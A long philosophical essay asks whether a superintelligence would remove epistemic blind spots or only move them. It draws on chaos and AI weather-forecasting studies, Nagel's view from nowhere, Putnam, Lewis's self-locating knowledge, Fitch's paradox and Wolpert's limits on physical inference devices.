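# Does Superintelligence Remove Epistemic Blind Spots or Only Move Them?

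## The claim, and how to tell a moved blind spot from a removed one

A superintelligence is a hypothetical reasoner that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. Writers disagree about what it would fail to see. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence* (2026), the essayist Reginald Raye wrote, "Superintelligence doesn't give you a god's-eye view, it just moves your blind spot." A god's-eye view is, roughly, a complete and correct description of the world that doesn't depend on anyone's position in it.

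The thought is much older than the essay. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes a resemblance between them, and that no observation can prove the assumption. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that formal systems and computer programs must leave some questions unsettled. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, could already list more than forty results that bear on the limits of AI, although they mark several as unproven. Raye adds a memorable phrase and a good deal of sweep. He holds that the limits come from logic, computation and physics, and so apply to every agent, evolved or engineered. (He claims all of the words and four fifths of the argument, and blames the rest on Claude Opus 5, an AI model.)

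Raye names three things that no intelligence can do, however advanced, and calls the list incomplete. An intelligence cannot verify its own soundness, meaning that its methods lead only to true conclusions. It cannot fully audit why it reached its conclusions. It also cannot rule out that it is systematically wrong in some way it cannot detect. To support these claims, he cites results from mathematical logic, including Löb's theorem, which restricts what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. He adds that a group of superintelligences would do no better than one. The essay gives each theorem only a sentence or two, so most of the argument connecting the theorems to the list still has to be made.

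### Blind spots and known limits

The human eye has no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People do not notice the gap, and most learn about it only from a trick with a dot on a sheet of paper.

Similarly, a blind spot in reasoning is an error or gap that the reasoner cannot detect with its present resources. Those resources make up the reasoner's vantage point: its location, evidence, starting assumptions, concepts and methods. A new instrument or a colleague may later expose the error.

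A known limit is something that a reasoner cannot find out but can know that it cannot find out. Much of Raye's essay concerns known limits, such as computational hardness. Many planning and scheduling problems belong to a class called NP, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. If P≠NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe, then no method can solve the hardest of these problems that efficiently in every case. For example, a plan with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ possible combinations. A machine a billion times faster that tried every combination could handle only about 30 more choices in the same time, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. Shortcuts do much better on many actual problems, and a superintelligence would presumably have excellent ones. Where they fail, the reasoner has no plan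 that passes the check, and it knows that it has none.

Chaos sets a second kind of limit, which we can calculate exactly. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to answer the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect vast enough to know the past and future with certainty. They assume a superintelligence with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, constrained only by the laws of physics, so any limit they find for it also applies to weaker reasoners.

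Suppose that a forecaster's initial error e₀ doubles every d days and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E. The forecast then lasts

T = d × log₂(E / e₀) days,

and measurements k times finer add d × log₂(k) days. If errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times finer add 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Measurements a million times finer add about 40. The forecaster can work this out before paying for the instruments.

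The calculation is probably too generous for weather, because it assumes that tiny errors double no faster than large ones. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran ICON, a conventional model that solves the physical equations of the atmosphere, with initial errors ranging from today's typical size down to a thousandth of it. Reducing the errors to about a tenth of today's size extended the forecast horizon at a steady rate. Further reductions helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days, because very small errors grow extremely fast in storm clouds and then spread to larger weather patterns. The experiment covers a single starting date, and the figure depends on how much forecast error one accepts, but the result agrees with earlier work.

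*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) disputes the traditional limit of about two weeks on weather forecasting. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that actually followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a smaller set with a longer fitting period, some skill lasted beyond 30 days. The same starting conditions cut the error of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%, at four days, which suggests that part of the adjustment compensated for GraphCast's own faults. A working forecaster does not have future weather to fit against, and Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting conditions exist, leaving open whether anyone could find them in time. The position of the limit is therefore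 in dispute, but anyone who follows the argument knows that the question exists, so it is not a blind spot for them.

Causation is another case. Suppose a survey of 100 people finds 40 who sleep badly and feel low, 40 who do neither, 10 who only sleep badly and 10 who only feel low. Bad sleep might cause low mood, in which case half the people sleep badly, and 80% of them feel low, compared with 20% of the good sleepers. Or low mood might cause bad sleep, with the same percentages in the other direction. Both hypotheses predict the survey's numbers exactly, and both would still fit equally well if the survey covered a billion people.

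An experiment can separate the two explanations. Researchers could keep a random half of the subjects awake and make sure the other half sleep well. If sleep drives mood, 80% of the tired group and 20% of the rested group should feel low. If mood drives sleep, the figure should be 50% in both groups. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify this kind of problem as "indistinguishability". Different causes produce the same data, so more of the same data cannot reveal which cause is responsible. Raye illustrates the point with a superintelligence sealed in a room with all the data humanity has ever collected. To find the cause, it would have to leave the room and intervene. But it could know this, and could even specify the experiment it needed.

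The distinction matters in practice because a reasoner can plan around a limit it knows about. When *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that people deal with unpredictable weather largely by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the next shot is controllable. Another complained that the essay conflated whether a superintelligence would be omniscient with whether it would have ample room to outdo humans. Both objections seem right, though neither affects the mathematics of chaos. But they don't apply to blind spots, because nobody prepares for an error they don't suspect.

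The same gap can be a known limit for one reasoner and a blind spot for another. A careful analyst reading the sleep survey recognizes that causation might run the other way, while a less careful one never considers it.

### What greater ability can do to a blind spot

Let A be a weaker reasoner with some blind spot, and B a stronger one. Four outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | What has become of A's blind spot |
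|---|---|
| Removed | B does not have A's undetectable error, and no new one has appeared in B |
| Shrunk | B has the same undetectable error, but in fewer cases |
| Moved | B does not have A's error but has another, which B cannot detect and some other observer could |
| Unchanged | B has the same undetectable error, as does every other reasoner |

Suppose A is a navigator who believes that a compass needle points to true north. It points to magnetic north, and A, who has only the compass, will never notice the error. If B also knows the stars and can correct the compass everywhere without making new mistakes, the blind spot has been removed. If B has a correction table that is wrong near the poles, and no way to check it there, the blind spot has shrunk. If B has thrown the compass away and trusts a satellite receiver that somebody is feeding false signals, the blind spot has moved. B no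 longer makes A's mistake but sails confidently to the wrong harbour, and a sailor with an old compass might notice the error. Navigation offers no obvious example of an unchanged blind spot, since some instrument would reveal most errors of position. Arguments for that outcome have to come from a more general subject, such as logic or physics.

A removed blind spot and a moved one look the same to B, because in both cases B can see what A got wrong and can find nothing wrong with itself. B's confidence is therefore poor evidence of which has happened. If an outside observer finds an error that B cannot detect and A did not make, the blind spot has moved. If the observer finds nothing, removal becomes more likely the better the search was, but that conclusion remains provisional. Nobody could ever give an example of an unchanged blind spot, because they would have to detect it first. Anyone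 who claims that one exists must argue generally that every reasoner has some such error, without identifying it.

AI weather models are close to a real example of a moved blind spot. A conventional model uses hand-built approximations for processes too small for its grid, such as individual clouds, and these approximations are a leading source of its uncertainty. An AI model learns how one state of the atmosphere follows another from about 40 years of past weather, and in doing so it also learns the average effect of the small processes. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures of skill.

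Yet the AI models don't reproduce the limit on how far better measurements can extend a forecast. Selz and Craig tested six of them, some on two kinds of processor, for nine set-ups in all. In four set-ups, reducing the initial error kept lengthening the forecast at a constant rate, however small the error became. Someone who had only those models would conclude that better measurements can extend a forecast indefinitely. In the other five, the gains levelled off somewhat, but because of numerical noise. Anyone with a physics-based model can spot the discrepancy.

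Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the gain and the loss to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this in a toy system with 8 slow and 256 fast variables, where they could control what the training data contained. An AI model trained on all the data reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but it forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than a model trained only on the slow variables at wide intervals. They then compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps ranging from 24 hours to one hour. With the shortest step, errors grew much more like they do in a physics-based model, but the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

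This case fits the definition imperfectly. Meteorologists knew that their approximations were crude, so the old error was hardly a blind spot. A weather model also has no beliefs about predictability, so the mistake would belong to whoever drew the conclusion from it. And Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that physics-based models have faults of their own, so disagreement with one does not by itself prove an AI model wrong. Still, the case shows that whatever improves a system at its main task can also cause it to stop representing a limit.

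### What the slogan claims and what the arguments support

The word "just" in Raye's slogan implies that a superintelligence would only move blind spots, without removing or shrinking any. This overstates Raye's own view. Near the end of the essay, he expects a superintelligence to escape limited working memory, motivated reasoning and fatigue with little effort. Some blind spots presumably come from these human limitations and would disappear or shrink with them.

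His main arguments have a different problem, which is that they describe limits that stay the same as intelligence increases. If P≠NP, that is equally true for a schoolchild and a superintelligence. The two stories about sleep and mood fit the same survey whoever reads it. Chaos limits how much anyone gains from better measurements. If these arguments concerned blind spots at all, they would support the outcome "unchanged". Mostly they do not, because a competent reasoner can know about each limit and allow for it. One can therefore accept all of them and still doubt that a superintelligence would have even one error it could not detect.

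Raye's three inabilities support the slogan better, because each concerns a reasoner's view of itself. He presents them as universal too, but even if every reasoner has some flaw it cannot find, the flaws may differ, and B may be able to find A's. Each reasoner could then have a known limit, that it cannot rule out a hidden error, while the particular error stayed hidden from it.

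## What a god's-eye view would be, and what it would leave out

A reasoner is in error when its beliefs differ from how things are. Anyone who suspects a superintelligence of hidden errors therefore assumes that things are a certain way regardless of what any reasoner believes. A god's-eye view would be a complete description of the way things are. Philosophers disagree about whether the idea of such a view makes sense and, if it does, about what even a perfect one would leave out.

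### Stepping back

A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. Someone who learns how light changes direction at the surface can explain why the stick looks bent from where they stand. Their new view includes the old one as an effect that it predicts.

In *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel describes the general method of objective thought. A thinker steps back from a view of the world and forms a new conception that includes the old view and its relation to the world. The old view then counts as an appearance, which the thinker can confirm or correct. The thinker can repeat the step on the new conception. Nagel developed the idea in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), whose title became the usual name for a view that belongs to no one in particular.

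Physics has been the method's great success, and Nagel divides its progress into stages. People first noticed that their perceptions come from things acting on their bodies. They then realized that the properties causing these perceptions also affect other objects and exist when nobody is looking, so the properties need not resemble what anyone sees or feels. Finally, they tried to describe the properties without mentioning how they appear to any perceiver, which meant leaving out colours, smells and tastes. A creature with none of our senses could learn the resulting physics if it could reason and do mathematics.

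For this picture of the physical world, Nagel refers his audience to the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who called it the absolute conception. In *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978), Williams began with the idea that knowledge is of what is there whether or not anybody knows it. Suppose two people describe a valley differently and both are right from where they stand. A wider account should then cover the valley, the two people and their positions, and show how one valley gave rise to both descriptions. If a third person disputes that account, we again need a wider one that explains this disagreement too. This series of accounts leads towards the absolute conception.

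Williams saw that if we fill in the absolute conception with today's physics, it becomes one more description that may be wrong, but if we say only that it is whatever all the descriptions describe, it is too empty to compare anything with. His solution was to specify the kind of concepts it would use, those that depend least on human senses and interests, without claiming to know everything it would contain. It would also have to explain how creatures with narrower views came to hold them.

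That last condition is hard to meet. In the navigators' case, B would have to know both where north is and why the compass misled A, and even then B's blind spot might have moved rather than disappeared.

Nagel thinks the process cannot finish, partly because an objective account cannot fully capture subjective experience. His example is a cockroach eating scrambled eggs. Even if a theory described the structure of the cockroach's sense of taste in great detail, we would still not know exactly how the eggs taste to it. He holds that no "objective intelligence, however powerful" could get past this limit.

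Nagel's limit applies to objective understanding, which describes experiences from outside. He allows that a being with total imaginative power could understand them all. A superintelligence might be able to take up a cockroach's point of view in another way, such as by running a detailed copy of its nervous system, but whether that would work depends on disputed questions about consciousness. Either way, the gap is a known limit, since Nagel says that an objective conception is false unless it acknowledges that it is incomplete.

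In *A Passion for the Beyond*, his review of Nagel's *The View from Nowhere*, Williams found it hard to tell what Nagel meant by concluding that reality is not just objective reality. This sounds as if some things exist objectively and others do not. But on Nagel's own account, objectivity is a feature of a way of understanding, and applies to things only indirectly.

Nagel's other reason concerns the thinker who steps back. Sedivy (2009) explains in *Nagel* that the book pictures a series of conceptions of the world, each contained in the next. Ours contains those of more limited creatures, and larger ones contain ours. We might reach some of the larger ones through new discoveries, but not all of them. (Whether some concepts lie beyond a given mind is a separate question.) Stepping back therefore produces doubt along with knowledge, because each time a thinker discovers that its previous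 view was partial, it gains a reason to suspect its current one.

The book's chapter on freedom has a section called "The Blind Spot". Suppose someone must choose between a secure job and a fascinating one with uncertain funding. They take the secure job and say they wanted security. If they had taken the other job, they could have explained that equally well by their interest in the work. Because the reasons make either choice understandable, they do not explain why the person acted on one set of reasons rather than the other.

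Heysse (1998), in *Freedom, Transparency and the Public Sphere*, writes that the chooser's perspective has a blind spot "which does not appear as such". When someone gives reasons for a choice, the explanation seems complete to them, although some hidden influence may have made those reasons attractive. A more detached observer might find the influence, but to that observer the choice looks like one more event in the course of the world, and they lose sight of anybody choosing.

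Heysse objects that Nagel wants an explanation that would satisfy the gods, whereas people explain things in answer to particular questions. His example is Robinson Crusoe, who gave up a comfortable life to go to sea. Crusoe only doubts that the decision was his own when he looks back and finds that nothing he wanted or believed explains it. This seems right about when people start to doubt themselves, but it also means that people don't think to question influences that give them a sensible reason for a decision.

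### Whether the idea makes sense

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that there is no god's-eye view for anyone to approach. He rejected the belief that the world consists of a fixed set of objects, independent of any mind, and that there is exactly one true and complete description of it.

One of Putnam's arguments concerns how words refer to things. Suppose a tiny language has two names, "Ann" and "Bob", and one other word, "tall". Ann is tall and Bob is not. Now let "Ann" refer to Bob, let "Bob" refer to Ann, and let "tall" apply to whoever is not tall. The sentence "Ann is tall" now means that Bob is not tall, so it is still true. "Bob is tall" now means that Ann is not tall, so it is still false. Putnam proved a much more general result: swaps of this kind can leave every sentence of a language as true or false as it was before, in every possible situation. So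 even a complete list of true sentences does not settle what their words refer to. Somebody who could compare the words with the things from outside might see the correct pairing, but nobody can make that comparison.

Putnam also denied that the world comes already divided into objects. In a later book, he imagined a world with three individuals. One logician counts three objects, while another, who also treats every combination of individuals as an object, counts seven. Putnam thought neither was wrong, and that there is no answer to how many objects there are until somebody chooses what to count as an object.

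The second argument looks weaker than the first. A single description can record that there are three individuals and seven combinations, counting each individual as a combination of one, and explain how each logician arrived at a number, which is what Williams asked of a wider account. The first argument, about words, is harder to answer. The American philosopher David Lewis replied that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, and that words attach to the natural groups. Putnam's response to such replies was that they only add more words, which can be reinterpreted like the rest.

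If Putnam is right, that also weakens the case for permanent blind spots. He held that a true belief is, roughly, one that inquirers would be justified in holding under ideal conditions. Actual reasoners may fall short of those conditions and so have blind spots, but a belief that would survive ideal inquiry could not be wrong. He argued, for instance, that a brain that had always been in a vat, fed with electrical signals, could not have the true thought that it was in a vat, because its word "vat" would have no connection with real vats. A blind spot could persist unchanged only if every actual reasoner fell short of the ideal in the same way. Nagel's realism sets no such limit on error, but someone who uses Putnam to reject the god's-eye view can't then claim that all possible inquiry might be wrong by the standard of that view.

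Donna Haraway criticised people who claim to have such a view. In "Situated Knowledges" (1988), she called the claim a "god trick", the illusion of "seeing everything from nowhere" (quoted in Ye 2024, *And Then the Hammer Broke*). One of her examples is colour photographs of the outer planets. A particular telescope in a particular place collects radiation, and software turns the signals into colours, but the viewer forgets all this and feels present at the planet. Haraway wanted people to take responsibility for where they are looking from. She did not conclude that there is no real world, or that instruments are useless.

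Ye argues that the trick has changed since 1988. The telescopes Haraway wrote about recorded signals, which people then interpreted. A modern machine-vision system also does the interpreting, so people are now tempted to treat its answer as objective. But the system has a position too. Ye describes how machine-vision researchers moved from writing rules for recognizing objects to collecting large, varied and accurately labelled sets of images. People pointed the cameras and chose the labels. A superintelligence that learned from such data would start with a vantage point that nobody had designed.

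Some critics go further and say that all facts are relative to a perspective. In *Moderate Physical Perspectivalism* (2024), the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam calls this view strong physical perspectivalism. It draws on quantum mechanics, where two observers can seemingly give different and equally correct accounts of the same system. On this view, any physical system can have a perspective, even if it has no mind. Adlam suspects that some of the view's appeal comes from humility. Its supporters may reason that, because every observer has limits, science can only show us facts relative to some observer, so we should not believe in any others.

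Adlam replies that the conclusion undermines the humility it started from. According to the strong view, the statement "There are features of reality which my perspective fails to grasp" can be true only relative to some perspective. It cannot be true relative to the speaker's perspective, because it concerns what lies outside that perspective. For it to be true relative to somebody else's, that person would need access to what the speaker's perspective contains. That access would connect the two perspectives, and the connection would be a fact that does not depend on either of them. If the connection is instead relative to a third person's perspective, the same problem arises again.

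The strong perspectivalist can't resist the first step by pointing out that a person in a hallway can say, without leaving it, that the house has rooms they have not seen. That claim makes sense only if the rooms exist whether or not anyone sees them, and the strong perspectivalist denies that any facts are independent of perspective in this way.

The objection does not apply to Haraway or to anyone else who says only that our *knowledge* is tied to a perspective. Adlam thinks something like this is probably true of limits that all humans share. Her argument puts a condition on talk of blind spots, including Raye's slogan. Anyone who says that every intelligence misses something must believe there is a reality to miss. The argument does not give anyone a god's-eye view.

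Adlam's own position is that facts independent of any perspective do exist, but that they are abstract, and observers have to translate them before they can use them. Special relativity gives a good example. Suppose a ship travels three light-years, as measured from Earth, at three fifths of the speed of light. People on Earth measure five years between departure and arrival, and the passengers measure four. Yet both can calculate the same quantity, the square root of time squared minus distance squared, with time in years and distance in light-years:

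Earth: √(5² − 3²) = 4

Ship: √(4² − 0²) = 4

The distance for the ship is zero because the passengers are present at both events without moving from their seats. Physicists combine the time and distance between two events into a quantity called the interval, which is the same for everyone. A complete table of intervals would be part of a god's-eye view. But readers could not work out from the table alone whether their own watch will show four years or five. They would also need to know whether they are on the ship.

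### Two gods who know everything except which one they are

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, illustrates this sort of ignorance by imagining a world with two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows every true proposition about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is.

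Lewis treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. Learning a proposition rules out the worlds where it is false. The gods have ruled out every world except their own, so no further proposition could help them. Yet each god still doesn't know which of two places he is in. He lacks one bit of knowledge, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a perfect description of the world does not contain it. Laplace's intellect, with its list of every particle, could also lack this kind of knowledge.

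Lewis calls this kind of knowledge *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". He suggests treating it as knowing that one has a property, such as living on the tallest mountain, and he argues that ordinary factual knowledge is a special case. For example, someone who knows that a glue dissolves in acetone knows that they live in a world where it does.

Nagel faced the same puzzle when he asked what kind of fact it was that he was Thomas Nagel. A description of the world from no particular point of view includes Nagel among the world's inhabitants, but it seems unable to include the further fact that he is the one thinking about it. He answered that the description can "close over itself" when the thinker finds his own place in the world he has described.

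Lewis built on John Perry, who showed how such knowledge affects what people do. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was the shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he thought, "I am making a mess." Perry called "I" an essential indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it and which no description can replace. The philosopher Neil Feit generalizes the argument. Whatever the description, I can believe that the person who fits it is left-handed without believing that I am left-handed, if I don't realize that I fit it.

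In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that first-person beliefs are special. They compare Perry's shopper with much older puzzles about names. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but does not believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. She has two ways of thinking of one person, just as Perry had two ways of thinking of himself.

Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone cannot solve the puzzles about oneself. Lois could learn from a newspaper that Clark Kent is Superman, but the two gods already know everything a newspaper could report. They also point out that anybody can think of Superman as Clark Kent, but only Perry can think of Perry in the way he does when he thinks "I".

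Cappelen and Dever can answer that an agent may act well without any such thought. A heating system could follow the rule "when room 12 is cold, turn on the heater in room 12" with no representation of itself. This works only because an electrician has put the thermometer in room 12. If someone moves it to room 13, the system will heat room 12 when room 13 is cold, and nothing in its rule will reveal the mistake. An agent without self-locating beliefs still depends on its location, and has one less way of noticing when it is wrong.

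A god might not be able to find out which god he is by looking at what he is throwing. Lewis suggests that the gods may see every part of their world equally well and so, unlike an ordinary observer with a much worse view, cannot tell where they are seeing it from.

Another of Perry's cases, which Lewis retells, shows the method. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory in the Stanford library. He reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library, and still does not know who or where he is. But he can also see his surroundings. If he concludes from the books that exactly one person in the world has this view, and that the person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five on floor six, he can work out who and where he is. He could not have done so from the books alone, and probably not from the view of the shelves alone.

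A superintelligence could use the same method, and would presumably need less information. The hard case is when it has exact duplicates. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program run on identical machines with identical inputs, and each has a complete description of all the machines. A copy that wants to know which one it is lacks about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Looking around doesn't help as long as every copy sees the same thing, but any difference between them can help. Suppose each machine tosses a fair coin 20 times and the description lists every machine's results. A copy that watches its own tosses can find its machine in the description, and the chance that some other machine produced the same sequence is about one in a thousand.

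The gods' ignorance is a known limit, because they know that they don't know which god they are. A mistake about the same thing could be a blind spot. If the god with the thunderbolts were convinced that he was the one with the manna, he would still have no false beliefs about the world as a whole, so checking those beliefs would not reveal his mistake. He would have to look at what was in his hands and trust what he saw. The navigator who relies on false satellite signals has a similar problem, because even a perfect chart would not correct the false position they give.

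Some philosophers think that self-locating knowledge makes omniscience impossible. In *Some Neglected Problems of Omniscience*, Grim (1983) thinks it rules out an all-knowing God, although he expects a weaker notion to remain defensible. Lingens eventually learns something he would express as "I am in aisle five." A being that knew everything would have to know that too, but its thought "I am in aisle five" would be false unless it was there.

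Edward Wierenga answered Grim by appealing to first-person propositions. Torre, in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being*, thinks this answer fails. He argues that Lewis's theory gives two senses in which one person can know what another knows about himself, and that one of them allows for an omniscient being. This dispute matters little for a superintelligence, because it can know where Lingens is and that Lingens knows this, and it has no use for the belief that it is Lingens.

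### Whether an omniscient being could know that nothing escapes it

In "Is Omniscience Possible?" (1963), Roland Puccetti pointed out that a being that knew everything would also have to know that there was nothing it did not know. It is hard to see how it could know this. None of the facts it had would show that it had them all. If it searched for a missing fact and found none, that might be because its search could not reach the fact.

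One reply is that omniscience guarantees this knowledge by definition. Grim notes that the standard definition requires only that a being know every truth, so the being could also have false beliefs. It might know that the Earth is round, also believe that it is flat, and know that it was contradicting itself. If we instead require only that it believe all truths and no falsehoods, its beliefs could have come from rumour. Grim's final definition requires a being to believe all truths and nothing else, and to know everything it believes.

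If a being meets this definition, then "No truth escapes me" is true, so the being believes it and therefore knows it. Puccetti's extra fact is one of the facts the being already knows.

This works as logic, but it does not explain how the being knows. A second being could have a single undetectable gap in its knowledge and be just as sure that no truth escapes it. By definition, only the first being knows that it has no gaps, but the definition gives neither being a way to tell which one it is. A believer in God can say that God's knowledge does not come from searching or from evidence, so the question of how God checked does not arise. No one can say this of a superintelligence, because it is a physical system that has to learn about the world through instruments and inference.

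A reasoner can sometimes prove that a list is complete. For example, anyone can confirm that there are exactly 25 prime numbers below 100 by testing the 99 numbers. This works because we know beforehand every number that could be on the list. A superintelligence could give the same kind of proof about a circuit diagram or a chess position with few pieces. But nobody has a rule that specifies beforehand everything that could be a fact.

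Grim doubts that a complete list of truths could exist. His argument uses the set K of everything an omniscient being believes, and the sentence "This sentence is not in K." If the sentence is in K, the being believes something false, and if it isn't, the being has missed a truth. Grim thinks the most plausible reply is that the sentence doesn't express anything, so there is no truth to miss, but he finds problems with that too. His related puzzles apply to any being, however modest its claims.

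A superintelligence could tolerate most of these gaps. It would rarely need to know how eggs taste to a cockroach, and it could usually find out where it was by looking. Looking can also reveal gaps in its picture of the world, because a failed prediction shows that the picture is wrong or incomplete somewhere. But successful predictions don't show that the picture is complete. The superintelligence may have missed something that makes no difference its instruments can detect, or it may not have looked in the right place yet. More intelligence would help it choose better places to look, but it would still have to choose them using the picture it already had.

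## Facts about itself that a reasoner cannot get right

Ann's vase broke this morning while she was out, and Bob saw it fall. Bob knows that the sentence "The vase is broken and Ann does not know it" is true, but Ann cannot know this. To know the whole sentence, she would have to know that the vase is broken. Since people can only know what is true, it would also have to be true that she does not know the vase is broken, which is a contradiction.

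The philosopher Roy Sorensen, author of *Blindspots* (1988), calls propositions like this blindspots. *Hope, knowledge, and blindspots* (Dodd, 2017) defines a blindspot for a person at a given time as a consistent proposition that the person cannot know at that time. This differs from a blind spot in the sense of an undetectable error. Ann just hasn't heard about the vase, and Bob can tell her. She then knows that it is broken, and the sentence about her ignorance becomes false. This closes the gap in her knowledge without creating a new one for her or anybody else.

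Ann might even have suspected the truth on her way home if she remembered leaving the vase near the cat. *Epistemic Paradoxes*, Sorensen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "There is intelligent extra-terrestrial life but no one knows it", which anybody can suspect even though nobody can know it.

Better logic does not remove blindspots of this kind. A reasoner that never contradicts itself and accepts every consequence of its beliefs still cannot rationally believe "Polar bears have black skin, but I do not believe it". Sorensen points out that the same is true of any proposition that attributes a specific error to the reasoner considering it. Other reasoners can believe the proposition, so two perfect reasoners with the same impersonal evidence may disagree.

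A reasoner can more easily admit to errors in general. In 1965 D. C. Makinson described an author who believes every statement in their book but also believes that at least one is wrong, because books usually contain errors. Suppose the book contains 1,000 statements, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The author should be nearly certain of each statement and still expect a mistake somewhere. If a superintelligence made a thousand times fewer mistakes per statement but a thousand times as many statements, the chance that all of them were true would still be about 37%.

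Learning something can create a blindspot. A teacher tells a class that meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday that there will be a surprise test next week, meaning that the students will not know the day beforehand. By Thursday there has been no test. The announcement now implies that the test is on Friday and that the students do not know it. The teacher's colleagues can know this, but the students can't, for the same reason that Ann can't know the sentence about the vase. Sorensen concludes that the students knew on Sunday that the announcement was true and have since lost that knowledge, although they have forgotten nothing and know more about the week than they did. (W. V. Quine thought that they never knew it.)

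In 1963, Frederic Fitch published a proof that extends Ann's problem to everybody. Let p be a truth that nobody ever knows, perhaps that a certain oak had an even number of leaves on a certain day in the year 1000.

1. The sentence "p is true and nobody ever knows p" is true.
2. Suppose somebody knows that sentence. Then they know p.
3. What they know is true, so nobody ever knows p.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so nobody can know the sentence.

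If some truth is unknown, then some truth is unknowable. Fitch got the proof in 1945 from an anonymous referee, later identified as the logician Alonzo Church. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability*, the proof is a problem for philosophers who hold that every truth could be known, because their view then implies that every truth is known. Timothy Williamson called this an embarrassment for those philosophers rather than a paradox, since it is not common sense that every truth is knowable.

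A superintelligence would still be a physical system with limited time and instruments, so there would presumably be truths that neither it nor anyone else ever learned. Fitch's theorem implies that there would then also be truths that nobody could know, but this would limit a superintelligence very little. If nobody ever counted the leaves on a certain tree, for example, somebody could still have learned the number. The unknowable truth is that the tree has that number of leaves and nobody knows it, which adds to the number only the fact that nobody knows it. A superintelligence could follow Fitch's proof, so it could know that it had this limit.

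The medieval philosopher John Buridan found a harder case, the sentence "You do not believe this sentence." If you believe it, it is false, and if you don't, it is true. Anyone who knows what you believe can work out whether the sentence is true, but unlike Ann, you aren't helped by being told. The physicist David Wolpert obtained a similar result without using a sentence that refers to itself, which many people would suspect is a trick. He considered machines that are part of the world they make predictions about.

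### Laplace's demon inside the universe

Later writers called Laplace's all-knowing intellect a demon. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, asks what the demon could know if it were a physical thing inside the universe it predicts. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering the whole of space and time. Every physical fact depends on which history, u, is the actual one. Facts about the demon do too, so Wolpert describes it by two functions on U:

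- The setup function X(u) is the device's setup in history u, which includes its question, its data and its program.
- The conclusion function Y(u) is its final answer in history u, either yes (1) or no (−1). Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Wolpert calls the pair (X, Y) an inference device. This is a minimal description of a reasoner, but he argues that it fits anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls.

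Now let Γ (the Greek letter gamma) be the quantity we want to know about, with at least two possible values. The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

In other words, for each question of the form "Is the value γ?", some setup guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert's smallest example has three possible histories. If we take Γ to be the weather, it looks like this:

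| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Weather Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | dry |
| b | 2 | no | dry |
| c | 1 | no | wet |

To find out whether the weather is dry, we use setup 1. The history is then a or c, and the device answers yes in the dry one and no in the wet one. To find out whether it is wet, we use setup 2. The history is then b, in which the weather is dry and the device correctly answers no. Each question has a setup that guarantees a correct answer, so the device weakly infers the weather.

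The device's answer about wet weather is right by accident, because it answers no and no wet history happens to contain setup 2. Wolpert acknowledges that his definition counts such answers as correct. This leniency strengthens his impossibility results, because a device that fails his test would also fail a stricter one. It weakens his results about what devices can do, since some of those devices might not pass a stricter test.

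Wolpert's first demon theorem is that for every device there is some quantity that it does not infer. The proof uses the device's own answer as that quantity. If the question is "Is your answer no?", the device is correct only if it answers yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible however the device is set up.

The question does not have to mention the device. An engineer could connect the device to a lamp that comes on at noon if the device has answered no and stays off if it has answered yes. If we ask the device at eleven o'clock whether the lamp will be on at noon, either answer will be wrong. Wolpert's own version needs no wiring. We take every possible state of the universe in which the device is answering yes at eleven, and use the laws of physics to work out what each state will have become by noon. We then ask the device whether the universe at noon will be outside the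 resulting collection of states.

The proof does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, and it holds even for devices that can calculate things no ordinary computer can. A complete model of itself would not help the device, since the model would have to include its final answer. Nor would being told the truth. Suppose somebody who can see the future tells the device that the lamp will be off. The lamp will be off only if the device answers yes, meaning that the lamp will be on, so what the device was told is true only if its answer is wrong.

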